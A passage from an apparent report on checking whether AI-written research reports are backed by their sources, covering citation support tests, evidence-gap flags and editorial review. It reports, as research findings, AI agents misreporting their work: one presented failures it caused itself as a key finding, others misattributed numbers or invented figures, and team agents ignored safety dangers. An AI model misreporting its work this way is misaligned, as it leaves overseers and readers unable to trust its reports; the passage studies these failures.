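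A source may support only part of a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. In one set of results, the quotes fully supported 223 of Claude Sonnet 5's 621 cited claims and partly supported another 392. Its score was 36% when only full support counted and 99% when partial support counted too. In nearly all the claims that fell short, the model had added something that wasn't in the quote.

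Those additions are small elaborations inside sentences with real citations. If the library draft read "The library reopened in March 2024 after 14 months of expensive work", the word "expensive" would have no source. A judge that checks only whether the page supports the sentence in general could easily miss the addition. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims helps, as long as the splitter makes "expensive" a separate claim.

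### Claims that need several sources

Sentence (b) depends on two visitor counts. If they came from separate pages, neither page alone would support the 41% increase, and a judge that reads one page at a time would reject a correct calculation. The main NLI check in *Cited but Unused* has this limitation because it scores a claim against each passage separately and keeps the highest score.

Giving the judge all the pages at once solves that problem but makes it easier for the judge to add an unstated assumption. It might combine the counts with the reopening date and accept that the redesign "proves" a success. *CompareDR* allows several sources to support a claim jointly but forbids the judge to supply missing premises. By that rule, (b) passes and (e) fails.

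Combining sources also makes judges less accurate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,913 claims about misleading information from Japanese social media. Scores dropped when the models had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources. All six also did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones. A single average doesn't show this difference, even though readers probably care most about the direct answers.

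### Right numbers attached to the wrong quantity

Software can check whether a number in the draft appears in the source, but a match doesn't show that the number refers to the same thing in both. If the library draft claimed 58,000 book loans a year, the search would find 58,000 in the notes, where it is the number of visits.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in papers by nine AI agents. Each agent had tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers, running its own experiments, as part of a benchmark whose makers released all the files. Two annotators labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the agents' papers. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results.

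The annotators traced 158 of the 211 numbers to the right result. They found 47 only in the wrong place and 6 nowhere in the files. One paper gave an error of 0.045 that was actually a standard deviation from another run. Others reported a competing method's result as their own, or a single run's result as an average.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misplace real numbers and rarely invent them. They found matches in the files for 47 of 53 numbers, but this alone is weak evidence because the files contain so many numbers that an invented one would probably match something too. In one of the researchers' tests, 88% of deliberately wrong values did. One paper's overhead multiplier of 1.57, for example, matched only a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds. The recurring patterns are stronger evidence, because a reported average would rarely match a standard deviation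 of the same measure by chance.

Their checker uses fixed rules instead of a language model:

1. **Match the value.** It looks for entries in the agent's result files that round to the reported number.
2. **Compare the context.** It counts the words that the text around the claim shares with the entry's label and file path. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(all distinct words in both) × √(words in the claim's context). If the claim has 9 words, the entry has 4 and they share 3, the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The minimum is 0.12.
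3. **Try decoys.** It repeats the comparison with ten nearby values, such as 0.4581 and 0.4585 for a reported 0.4583. The real value has to outscore all ten.

The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators had seen and asked for its verdict. The table shows how many claims each method accepted.

| Method | Traceable claims accepted | Other claims wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
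| Matching value only | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Matching value and context | 95 of 158 | 8 of 53 |
| Full checker, with decoys | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 150 of 158 | 19 of 53 |

The checker relies mostly on context to tell right numbers from misplaced ones. The decoys barely help with that, but they do help it reject made-up values. Without them, it would accept 18.9% of deliberately wrong numbers, and with them it accepts 1.3%.

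The full checker missed half of the traceable claims in this sample, and about two-thirds after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample. Most of the claims it didn't accept were traceable, so failing the check is a poor reason to delete a number. The checker works best together with the LLM. Among claims the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the checker and the LLM both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A person could then concentrate on the rest.

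The method works only for numbers with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and it needs result files with informative labels. It cannot check a word like "substantial".

### When a source agrees with a sentence it didn't produce

All these checks test whether a source supports a sentence, but not whether the model used the source to write it. A citation therefore passes even when the model wrote the sentence from memory and then cited a page that supports it, which researchers call post-rationalization.

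A drafter that cites while writing has the passages available as it chooses its words, but it can still post-rationalize. A citation step that runs after drafting, like Anthropic's, post-rationalizes by design because it adds sources to claims already written. Onweller and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of the two approaches that found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

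Repairing citations after drafting also has limits. Chaganti tried deleting unsupported claims, rewriting weak ones and reattaching their citations. All three raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported by about the same amount, but the reports then cited fewer of the papers they should have used. Letting the model read 1,500 characters of each source while drafting, instead of 400, raised the supported share from 45% to 58% without that loss.

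To find out where a claim came from, Abbas and colleagues took a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, such as a year, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. Suppose the passages said a library reopened in 2024, and the altered version said 1996. If the model now answered 1996, it had used the passages, but if it still answered 2024, it had relied on memory.

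Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that this test could classify came from memory. Among the five Qwen2.5 models, the share generally rose with size, from 1.2% to 13.3%. It also depended on how far off the false date was. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the share was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century, perhaps because an absurd date makes the model rely on memory. These percentages are therefore not fixed properties of the models, and the models are much smaller and older than those in current research products.

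The four larger models gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. The claims from memory aren't evidence-free elaboration, because the original passages did contain the fact. But a model that adds citations to claims from memory could just as easily cite a page that doesn't contain the fact.

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether an NLI verifier could identify claims that a model had made from memory, and it did no better than chance. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That makes sense for ordinary passages, but it doesn't explain their result. They had removed the true value from every passage, so each claim from memory contradicted the page it cited, and a judge that compared the dates should have caught it. Three other NLI models also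 failed. The experiment therefore suggests that these verifiers are bad at detecting changed dates, which is a problem for ordinary support checks too.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a test from a study by Wallat and colleagues. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited, then ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode.

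The citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 claims (13%) on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% of claims on a set based on web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did about as badly. These results show that a few matching words can attract a citation, but the model may still have taken its answer from the Ledger article rather than from memory.

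Other methods try to measure influence without planting anything. One removes a passage and measures how much this lowers the probability that the model writes the same sentence. Another compares the probability of the disputed word, such as a year, with all the passages and with none. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods by how well they ranked claims the model made from memory above other claims, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The single-word comparison scored about 0.79 on average, while removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67.

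Even the best of these detectors isn't accurate enough to use for flagging claims. It mainly detects whether the model could answer from memory, and a model that could may still have taken the fact from the page. Claims from memory are also fairly rare in these tests. Suppose 8 claims in 100 come from memory, and a detector catches 6 of them but wrongly flags a quarter of the other 92. An editor would get 23 false alarms and 6 correct flags. Evidence-free elaboration is easier to test for, because a sentence fails if the notes don't support it, wherever it came from.

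## Recognizing a gap in the evidence and reporting it

A support check needs a written sentence to test, but a pipeline can catch some problems before drafting by comparing its source notes with the brief. An evidence gap is information that the brief requires but the notes don't establish. The library report has one if its brief requires the cost of the renovation and the notes contain nothing about money.

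Evidence is sufficient for a question if a careful reader could answer it from that evidence alone. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a context, meaning the retrieved text, as sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text.

The definition doesn't require anyone to know A′ in advance, so a pipeline can apply it before writing any claims. A′ must be the right kind of answer, such as a sum of money for a question about cost, but it doesn't have to be true. A note with the wrong cost would still be sufficient, so this test finds missing evidence but not bad evidence.

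The reader may combine facts but not invent links between them. In an example from the paper, "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. The text would be sufficient if it also said that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Sufficiency is therefore a property of the whole set of passages, as *SURE-RAG* (2026) puts it.

### Four reasons a fact can be missing

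A fact can be missing from the notes because nobody searched for it, because a search found nothing, because the pipeline found a source but couldn't read it, or because nobody knows the fact. Each case needs a different sentence in the draft.

| Reason | What the pipeline needs on record | Sentence for the library report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody searched | No query about the cost | "This report does not cover the renovation's cost." |
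| A search found nothing | The queries and where they ran | "Searches of the council's website and the local paper found no figure for the cost." |
| The source was unreadable | The address and the error | "The council has published its accounts for the project, but the file would not open." |
| Nobody knows | A source that establishes this | "The council's auditor reported that nobody had kept a record of the cost." |

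Readers will act on these sentences. Someone who needs the cost should start searching in the first case, try other places in the second, open the file in the third and give up in the fourth. If the pipeline reports that no figure exists when it never searched, a reader who could have found one in five minutes may not try.

The last sentence needs a source of its own, because a failed search doesn't show that a fact is unknown. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark for research agents, describes this as the difference between "I have not found it yet" and "It does not exist". Under the rule in *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a model may give a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. A complete list of the council's building contracts for 2023 could show that it signed none for the library that year, but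 not that it signed none in 2022.

Even "a search found nothing" can be misleading, because many search tools return a first page of results without reporting what they left out. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that a stronger model can't supply information the tool never gave it. With page limits like MS-Agent's, the log could also show that the pipeline read a document even though the summarizer never received the part with the cost.

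### Checking the notes against the brief

A sufficiency check involves splitting the brief into separate questions, collecting the notes relevant to each, and deciding whether those notes cover the question fully, partly or not at all.

| Question | What the notes contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| When did the library reopen? | March 2024, after 14 months | covered |
| How have visits changed? | 41,000 a year before, 58,000 after | covered |
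| Did the redesign cause the change? | The order of events, but nothing on other causes | partly covered |
| What did the renovation cost? | Only how long it took | missing |
| What do residents think of it? | Only the number of visits | missing |

*FAIR-RAG* (2025), a system for answering questions from retrieved documents, works similarly. A model turns the question into a checklist of required findings, checks the evidence against it and lists the unconfirmed items as "intelligence gaps". The paper rejects ordinary summaries for this job because a fluent narrative tends to hide the gaps. *MuninAI* (2026), a research tool for small groups, is stricter and requires the agent that reads the sources to quote a supporting sentence before it answers, or else abstain.

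The easiest mistake is to assume that a note answers a question because both are about the same topic. A note on how long the renovation took doesn't answer a question about its cost. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) reports an example from a system for questions about Mexican regulations. After a change to the search, the number of questions with a sufficiently similar passage rose from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number whose passages contained the answer changed by only one. Anyone tracking only the first number would have thought that the system had closed most of its gaps.

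### How well models notice missing evidence

Retrieved text can make a model less likely to stop when the evidence runs out, so the simplest approach, telling the drafter to stop at that point, may not be enough. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is appropriate, since the documents answered some of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

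Those models date from 2024. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instructed 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99.3% of the questions for which the documents gave insufficient evidence. They also refused to answer up to 29.7% of the questions that the documents did answer. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do better, but pipelines often use small models like these for reading and note-taking.

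A pipeline can use a separate step just to check whether the evidence is sufficient. In Joren and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this correctly for 93% of 115 hand-labeled examples. Chen and colleagues built a larger test from pairs of cases, one with sufficient evidence and one without. In one example, the question is when the director of the film *Parasite* was born. The sufficient version has a passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his year of birth. The insufficient version replaces the second passage with one about an award the film won, so both passages are on topic but the year is missing.

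A method's score is the share of pairs in which it rates the side with sufficient evidence higher, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-6 Luna, asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient, scored 78.4%. Chen and colleagues' own method, RINSE, scored 83.7%. RINSE adds up three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small language model that reads the passages together treats them as sufficient.

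The comparison slightly favors RINSE because Luna gave only a yes or a no. On 26% to 57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, Luna gave both sides the same label, which counts as half a point. A real pipeline needs a yes or a no in the end. When Chen and colleagues used RINSE that way, to decide whether each of the 12 models should answer, the average share of insufficient cases that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, so about four-fifths of the bad answers remained. The share of answerable questions that got an answer also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

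The results can depend heavily on how researchers create the insufficient cases. If they pair a passage with an unrelated question, counting shared words correctly distinguishes sufficient from insufficient cases 99.3% of the time. With unanswerable questions that people wrote about the same passage, word counting gets 57.3%. A high score on the easy version is therefore weak evidence of the ability to detect gaps like the missing renovation cost, where the notes and the question share most of their words.

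These tests also use questions with short answers. A question like "What do residents think of it?" has no single answer, and three letters to the local paper would answer it only in part. Judging whether the evidence is sufficient is probably harder for such questions, and Joren and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't extend to summaries.

### Five ways to respond

A pipeline that finds a gap can search again, omit the point, narrow the claim, flag the gap or refer the question to the editor. The table shows each option applied to the sentence "The renovation required substantial investment."

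| Response | What happens to the sentence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search again | It waits while the pipeline looks for the council's accounts | Time and money, perhaps for nothing |
| Omit | The pipeline deletes it | Readers don't learn that the cost is missing |
| Narrow the claim | "The renovation took 14 months." | The question about cost has no answer |
| Flag the gap | "Searches of the council's website found no figure for the cost." | It takes up space and may be wrong |
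| Ask the editor | "The notes have no cost. Can you get it from the council, or should the report leave it out?" | Delay, and the editor's time |

Searching again makes sense when the fact probably exists, such as the cost of a public building. The search should target the missing item, since Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse as agents made more tool calls. The search also needs a stopping rule. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) limits the number of rounds. If key parts of the question still lack support when it reaches the limit, and new results have mostly stopped helping, it reports that it can't answer reliably from the available evidence.

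Narrowing a claim works best when the notes partly cover it. "Visits rose after the redesign" keeps what the notes establish and drops the claim about the cause. Narrowing doesn't help with the cost, because the result would be a claim about something else.

Deleting unsupported claims can make a report more faithful to its sources but can also remove citations to relevant work. Chaganti's study tested a small research agent on 63 tasks, each based on a real paper whose reference list supplied the relevant sources. Deletion raised faithfulness, the share of cited claims that their sources support, from 44% to 69%, but lowered the share of relevant papers cited from 39% to 27%. The product of the two, which Chaganti calls "trustworthy coverage", barely moved, from 0.17 to 0.18. Someone who checked only faithfulness would have seen a large improvement and missed the loss of relevant sources.

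The same study shows why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing exists. The collection that the agent searched contained every relevant paper, but in the main experiment its searches returned only 43% of them. The agent cited more than 90% of the papers it found, so most of the papers it left out were missed during the search, before drafting. If it had written "No other research exists on this question", that would have been false.

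Silent omission can also mislead when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose a councillor in another town is considering a similar redesign and reads a library report that covers the reopening and the rise in visits but not the cost. The councillor may conclude that the cost was unremarkable, when the pipeline searched for it and didn't find it. Wu's measure of necessary-fact recall would count the missing cost as a loss, but the councillor sees only the finished text. A drafter can reasonably cut an unsupported remark that the brief didn't ask for, but should tell readers when requested information is missing.

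One objection to stopping at every gap is that models are often right without sufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly from knowledge gained in training and partly by guessing on yes-or-no questions. They therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by 2% to 10%.

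Such an answer still has no source, so it belongs in a cited report only as labeled background. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to add a similar disclaimer to its answers.

### A flag that names the missing material

"More research is needed" is a gap flag, but nobody can act on it. A better model is FactReview, a system that checks the claims in scientific papers. Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, give each claim one of four statuses, which would apply to the library report like this:

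| Status | When it applies | Library example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence is enough to back the claim | "Visits rose by about 41%." |
| Flawed | The evidence shows an error that no reasonable explanation could remove | "Visits doubled." |
| Questioned | There is a specific doubt that the authors might resolve, or equally strong evidence on both sides | "The redesign caused the rise", if the library also extended its opening hours |
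| Unverified | The evidence is too thin for any other status | "The renovation required substantial investment." |

When FactReview labels a claim Unverified, it lists the missing materials. For example, if it can't run a paper's code, it records whether the code, the data or the trained model is unavailable. For a claim about a library building, the entry might read "Unverified. Missing: the building contract or the council's final accounts." An editor can then request those documents. FactReview starts from existing claims, but a pipeline could use the same format for checklist items before drafting.

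A language model judges each piece of evidence, and then an ordinary program assigns the status by fixed rules. When Yue and colleagues had the language model apply the same rules to the same evidence instead, the share of flawed or questionable claims labeled Supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. This suggests that a pipeline should also leave the final decision to flag a gap to ordinary software and use the model only to judge the evidence.

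If four checks apply to a claim, the lenient setting labels it Supported when at least one check finds sufficient support, the moderate setting requires three, and the strict setting requires all four. Going from moderate to lenient raised the share of sound claims labeled Supported from 77.6% to 84.7%, but it also raised the share of bad claims labeled Supported from 6.8% to 10.4%. The designer of a pipeline faces the same tradeoff between missing real gaps and flagging points that the notes cover.

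FactReview's Unverified label can mean either that it found too little evidence or that it reached its limit of 60 minutes or 10 million tokens before resolving the claim. Readers need the explanation as well as the label to tell which. In the user study, reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with FactReview's help and 5.6 without it, but the study tested the reports only as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the list of missing materials contributed.

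### Flags that mislead

A statement that evidence is missing is itself a claim, and it can be unsupported. Wikipedia's guide to AI writing describes chatbots that find nothing on a subject and then write that it isn't documented. One article stated that details of the history and economy of Kumarapediya "are not extensively documented in readily available sources". The guide calls this speculative, because a few failed searches don't show what has been documented.

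A pipeline can prevent some of these false flags by generating flags from its search log. In *PassiveQA* (2026), software selects the reason for a refusal before the language model phrases it. The question may be too vague, the available material may be related but not answer it, or the required information may be absent. A writing pipeline could similarly print "Searches found no figure for the cost" only if its log contains a search for the cost. The log won't show results that the search tool didn't return, so the flag should name the places searched and not claim that no figure exists.

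Other flags introduce guesswork. The guide quotes an article on the mountain Studniční hora that described information about its fauna as "limited in the provided search results" and then went on to what the mountain "likely supports". Readers can see that this is a guess, so it isn't evidence-free elaboration, but it tells them almost nothing about this mountain.

A worse draft, about a performer, stated that he "keeps much of his personal life private", which turns a lack of search results into a fact about his choices. This is evidence-free elaboration presented as a gap flag. The library equivalent would be "The council has not disclosed the cost", which implies that the council withheld a number it may have published. Any factual claim in the sentence after a flag needs its own source.

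Too many false flags can also make the accurate ones useless. The sufficiency judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) wrongly accepted only 6.44% of insufficient cases, but it rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. Suppose a brief has 40 items and the notes cover 30 of them. At those rates, the judge would flag about nine of the ten real gaps, plus nine or ten covered items. About half the flags would be wrong, and an editor might reasonably start skipping them.

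Human reviewers can be just as cautious. In FactReview's user study, they labeled 53.6% of the claims they assessed as Unverified. At that rate, a report that flagged every unverified claim would flag more than half of its claims.

FactReview's reports open with the most important problems and list Flawed and Questioned claims before Unverified ones. A writing pipeline could print flags only for items in the brief, combine related gaps into one sentence and keep the other flags in the editor's records. The library report would then need only one flag, near the top: "Searches of the council's website and the local paper found nothing on the renovation's cost or on residents' opinions of it."

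## Why editorial review misses unsupported claims

If a pipeline doesn't flag missing evidence, the review before publication is the last chance to catch it. The reviewer, whether a person or another model, can judge a good deal from the draft alone, but not whether its claims have any support.

### What the draft can show

Suppose an editor is reviewing the library report, and the brief asked for the cost of the renovation.

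| Question | What the editor needs |
|---|---|
| Is the report clear and well organized? | The draft |
| Does it address everything in the brief? | The draft and the brief |
| Does the council page give the reopening date? | The cited page |
| Does anything support "The renovation required substantial investment"? | All the notes |
| Did the pipeline look for the cost? | The search log |

Evidence-free elaboration weakens the second check the most. If the draft didn't mention the cost at all, the editor would probably notice. But the sentence about substantial investment fills the gap, so the report looks complete.

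Reading more closely won't solve this, for a simple reason:

1. Imagine two pipelines that produce the same draft, word for word, with no citation for the sentence about investment.
2. The first pipeline's notes include the council's accounts, and the drafter dropped the citation. The second pipeline's notes contain nothing about money.
3. The sentence is evidence-free elaboration only in the second draft.
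4. An editor who sees only the drafts has the same information about both, so has no basis for treating them differently.
5. Whatever the editor decides about the sentence will be wrong for one of them.

The editor could look up the cost, but that means redoing part of the research. A figure that supports the sentence would show only that it is true, not that the pipeline had any basis for it.

A finding with a precise number can have the same problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for the research group Epoch AI. Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Checking the number against the results would not have revealed the mistake, because the runs did fail. Only someone who looked at the setup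 could tell that Astra had caused the failures.

An editor who handles a different subject every day is less likely to notice problems in an AI-written article than someone who knows the subject. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an article that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from supplied data. The article looked acceptable on the surface, but a researcher who does this work regularly found so many problems with its style and accuracy that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier.

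### Can't an editor see that a sentence is generic?

One objection is that editors can spot most evidence-free elaboration without the notes, because it is general. For example, "The renovation required substantial investment" would fit any building.

An editor has good reason to query a vague sentence by asking "How much?", but the answer isn't in the draft. Vagueness also doesn't show that a claim is unsupported, since a vague sentence may have a source and a precise figure can be invented.

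Asking for more detail can make things worse if a model does the revision. AI-Q's refiner has instructions to add numbers to vague claims, which works if the notes contain a number. Otherwise the model may invent one, as TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often did, and the editor may then trust a sentence they would have questioned before. It is safer to ask for the source passage that supports the sentence and to let the model answer that there isn't one.

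### Quality scores and support

Automated reviewers often have the same limited view. According to the survey *Deep Research*, most methods for evaluating long reports ask an LLM judge to score general qualities such as factuality, structure and readability. A judge can assess structure from the report alone, but without sources it has to assess factuality from what it learned in training. It may therefore accept a sentence about library renovations because it sounds plausible, which is also why the drafter wrote it.

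Pipelines can get similar quality scores even when they differ widely in how well their claims are supported. TrajectoryKit had a citation recall of 7.1% and still scored about as well on quality as MS-Agent, whose recall was four times as high. Wu's ClaimProbe audit also found unsupported claims in pipelines whose rubric scores barely changed.

The commercial systems may show a similar mismatch. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade 100 reports from each of nine systems. Google's Gemini Deep Research came first with a quality score of 8.51, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 7.53. But Gemini Deep Research also had the highest share of misleading conclusions in the smoothing study by Singha Roy and colleagues. The two studies used different questions and probably different versions of the product, so this doesn't prove that the quality score was wrong. It does show that buyers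 can infer little from a high score about whether a report's claims are supported, especially when the judge and the winner come from the same company.

Even a judge that checks citations may not have the source text. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark examined in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, can give half credit when only a source's title is available. For example, a claim about the cost of a library renovation could earn half credit by citing a council page titled "Library renovation complete", even if the page never mentions the cost.

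People also seem to judge quality and support separately. For the same study, five experts ranked reports on computer science questions by overall preference, producing 600 pairwise comparisons. Their preferences matched an LLM judge's citation scores on only 42% of pairs. Guessing would match on about a third, because ties counted as a third outcome. On pairs where the experts agreed with one another, the match rose to between 58% and 59%.

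So experts do consider citations, but asking them which report is better is a poor way to find out which is better supported. The experts also agreed with each other on only 55% of pairs of reports, partly because they cared about different things. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. The result of an editorial review by one person may therefore depend heavily on who does it.

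Checking whether claims are supported also takes time. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The task took 90 minutes when it also included separate ratings, which involved checking five to eight claims per report against the evidence.

### When models review their own work

Many pipelines use the same model, or a closely related one, to write and review, and a model may favor its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse.

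The bias varies in strength. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly. But stories don't need sources, and even an unbiased reviewer can miss an unsupported claim. Two copies of a model learned the same things about how building projects usually go, so a sentence that one writes from memory tends to look right to the other. Using a different company's model as the reviewer might reduce favoritism, but it won't supply the missing notes.

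### Adding more reviewers

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding more agents to check one another's work is an effective alternative. The study covered software and consulting tasks, not source checking, but its teams divided work similarly to a writing pipeline, with each agent responsible for one part.

In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favor. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager split it among eight coders.

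The programs written by teams of agents missed more sick patients than those written by a single agent. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower. With the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they noticed a danger, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's responsibility.

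Srinivasan and colleagues tried three kinds of review: a dedicated reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. Other changes did better. The next table shows the estimated improvement over an ordinary team across five Claude models.

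| Setup | Additional sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Team with a shared group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Team with one agent responsible for safety | 26 points |
| Team with both the specification and the responsible agent | 32 points |

One agent, called the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file to fix a problem. Teams with a lead tested more and found more dangers. The written specification didn't increase testing, and seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts. By analogy, a style guide that demands a source for every claim might make a drafter more careful, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone checks.

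Differences in testing, noticing dangers and trying to fix them statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. That figure may be too high, because the model that labeled these behaviors had access to each run's outcome. It had to quote evidence for every label, but it may still have been biased toward finding failures in the bad runs. In a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviors explained the gap less clearly. Another limitation is that all the models were from Anthropic.

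The result is still relevant to writing pipelines because a report can be flawed even when each part looks fine. A section reviewer may approve "The renovation required substantial investment" because it assumes the researcher found the cost. The researcher may have reported everything it found and left the drafter to handle the missing cost. Each can do its assigned job, and the sentence will still be published unless one of them compares the finished report with the notes.

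### How accurately experts check reports

People don't necessarily check claims well even when they can look things up. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level knowledge in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed first-author paper. AI systems wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

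The specialists then judged 40 important or risky claims from each report. A quarter of the claims they received were hidden tests. Huang and colleagues made most of these by adding errors to real sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The rest were narrow claims whose sources clearly supported them. The specialists knew that hidden tests existed and that they had to pass them for full pay.

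The specialists got 60.8% of the test claims right, which is worse than it sounds because 120 of the 143 claims contained planted errors. If any kind of rejection counted as correct, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. On that assumption, the specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors, more than a quarter.

Next, the specialists saw an AI agent's verdict on each disputed claim, with its evidence, and decided whether it was stronger than their own. The counts below follow from Huang and colleagues' first-round percentages.

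| Before the audit | Test claims | Specialist right afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

Accuracy rose to 80.4%, higher than either the specialists (60.8%) or the agent (about 73%) had achieved alone. The specialists accepted most of the good corrections and rejected most of the bad ones. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%. No comparison group reviewed the claims again without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again.

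The last row of the table shows that when the specialist and the agent were both wrong, the audit fixed nothing. This is the most worrying result for evidence-free elaboration, because a smooth general statement that matches what everyone expects seems especially likely to fool both. If both accept it, there is no disagreement to review.

The choice of agent also matters. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool, accepted 99% of the supported claims in the full test set, but a third of the claims it accepted lacked adequate support. Huang and colleagues explain that such tools accept sources that merely share a claim's topic. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, was more balanced and judged 83.4% of claims correctly.

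DeepFact-Eval compares claims with the wider literature, not with a pipeline's notes, so it can approve a true sentence that the drafter wrote from memory. Its approval is useful for deciding whether to publish the sentence, but it won't show developers that their drafter is going beyond its notes.

Most publishers also can't afford to have experts check everything. Building the DeepFact benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking a report with 300 claims would take 125 hours. Automated checking with DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per claim using GPT-4.1, or about $350 for the same report. A cheaper version that checks ten related claims together cost $0.21 per claim but got only 76.3% right.

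### Readers and citations

Readers are the last reviewers, and citations tend to reassure them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a randomized experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

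Li and Aral showed some participants the answers without references and others the answers with clickable links. They randomly varied whether the linked references were valid or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid. References increased trust and made people more willing to share the answers, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid references.

References significantly increased trust for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI. They had a larger effect on people without a college degree. Participants who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but this evidently didn't lead them to trust the answers with bad references less.

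The participants were members of the public reading short answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how professional editors behave. A research report may also be harder to judge than an answer with a broken link, because most of the report's links work and lead to pages on the right topic.

Li and Aral also tested colored highlights that showed how confident the AI was in parts of its answer. The highlights lowered trust, whether they marked only doubtful passages or confident ones too. This could discourage companies from adding gap flags, although a flag such as "Searches found no figure for the cost" gives readers more useful information than a color does and may affect trust differently. A company that measures success by how much readers trust its reports still has a reason to add citations, even bad ones, and to leave out signs of doubt.

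### Two failures after publication

Human review has also missed problems in published work. The accounting firm KPMG withdrew a report on AI whose problems became public in June 2026, eight months after publication. Steven Rosenbaum's May 2026 book contained false quotations even though it had a fact-checker.

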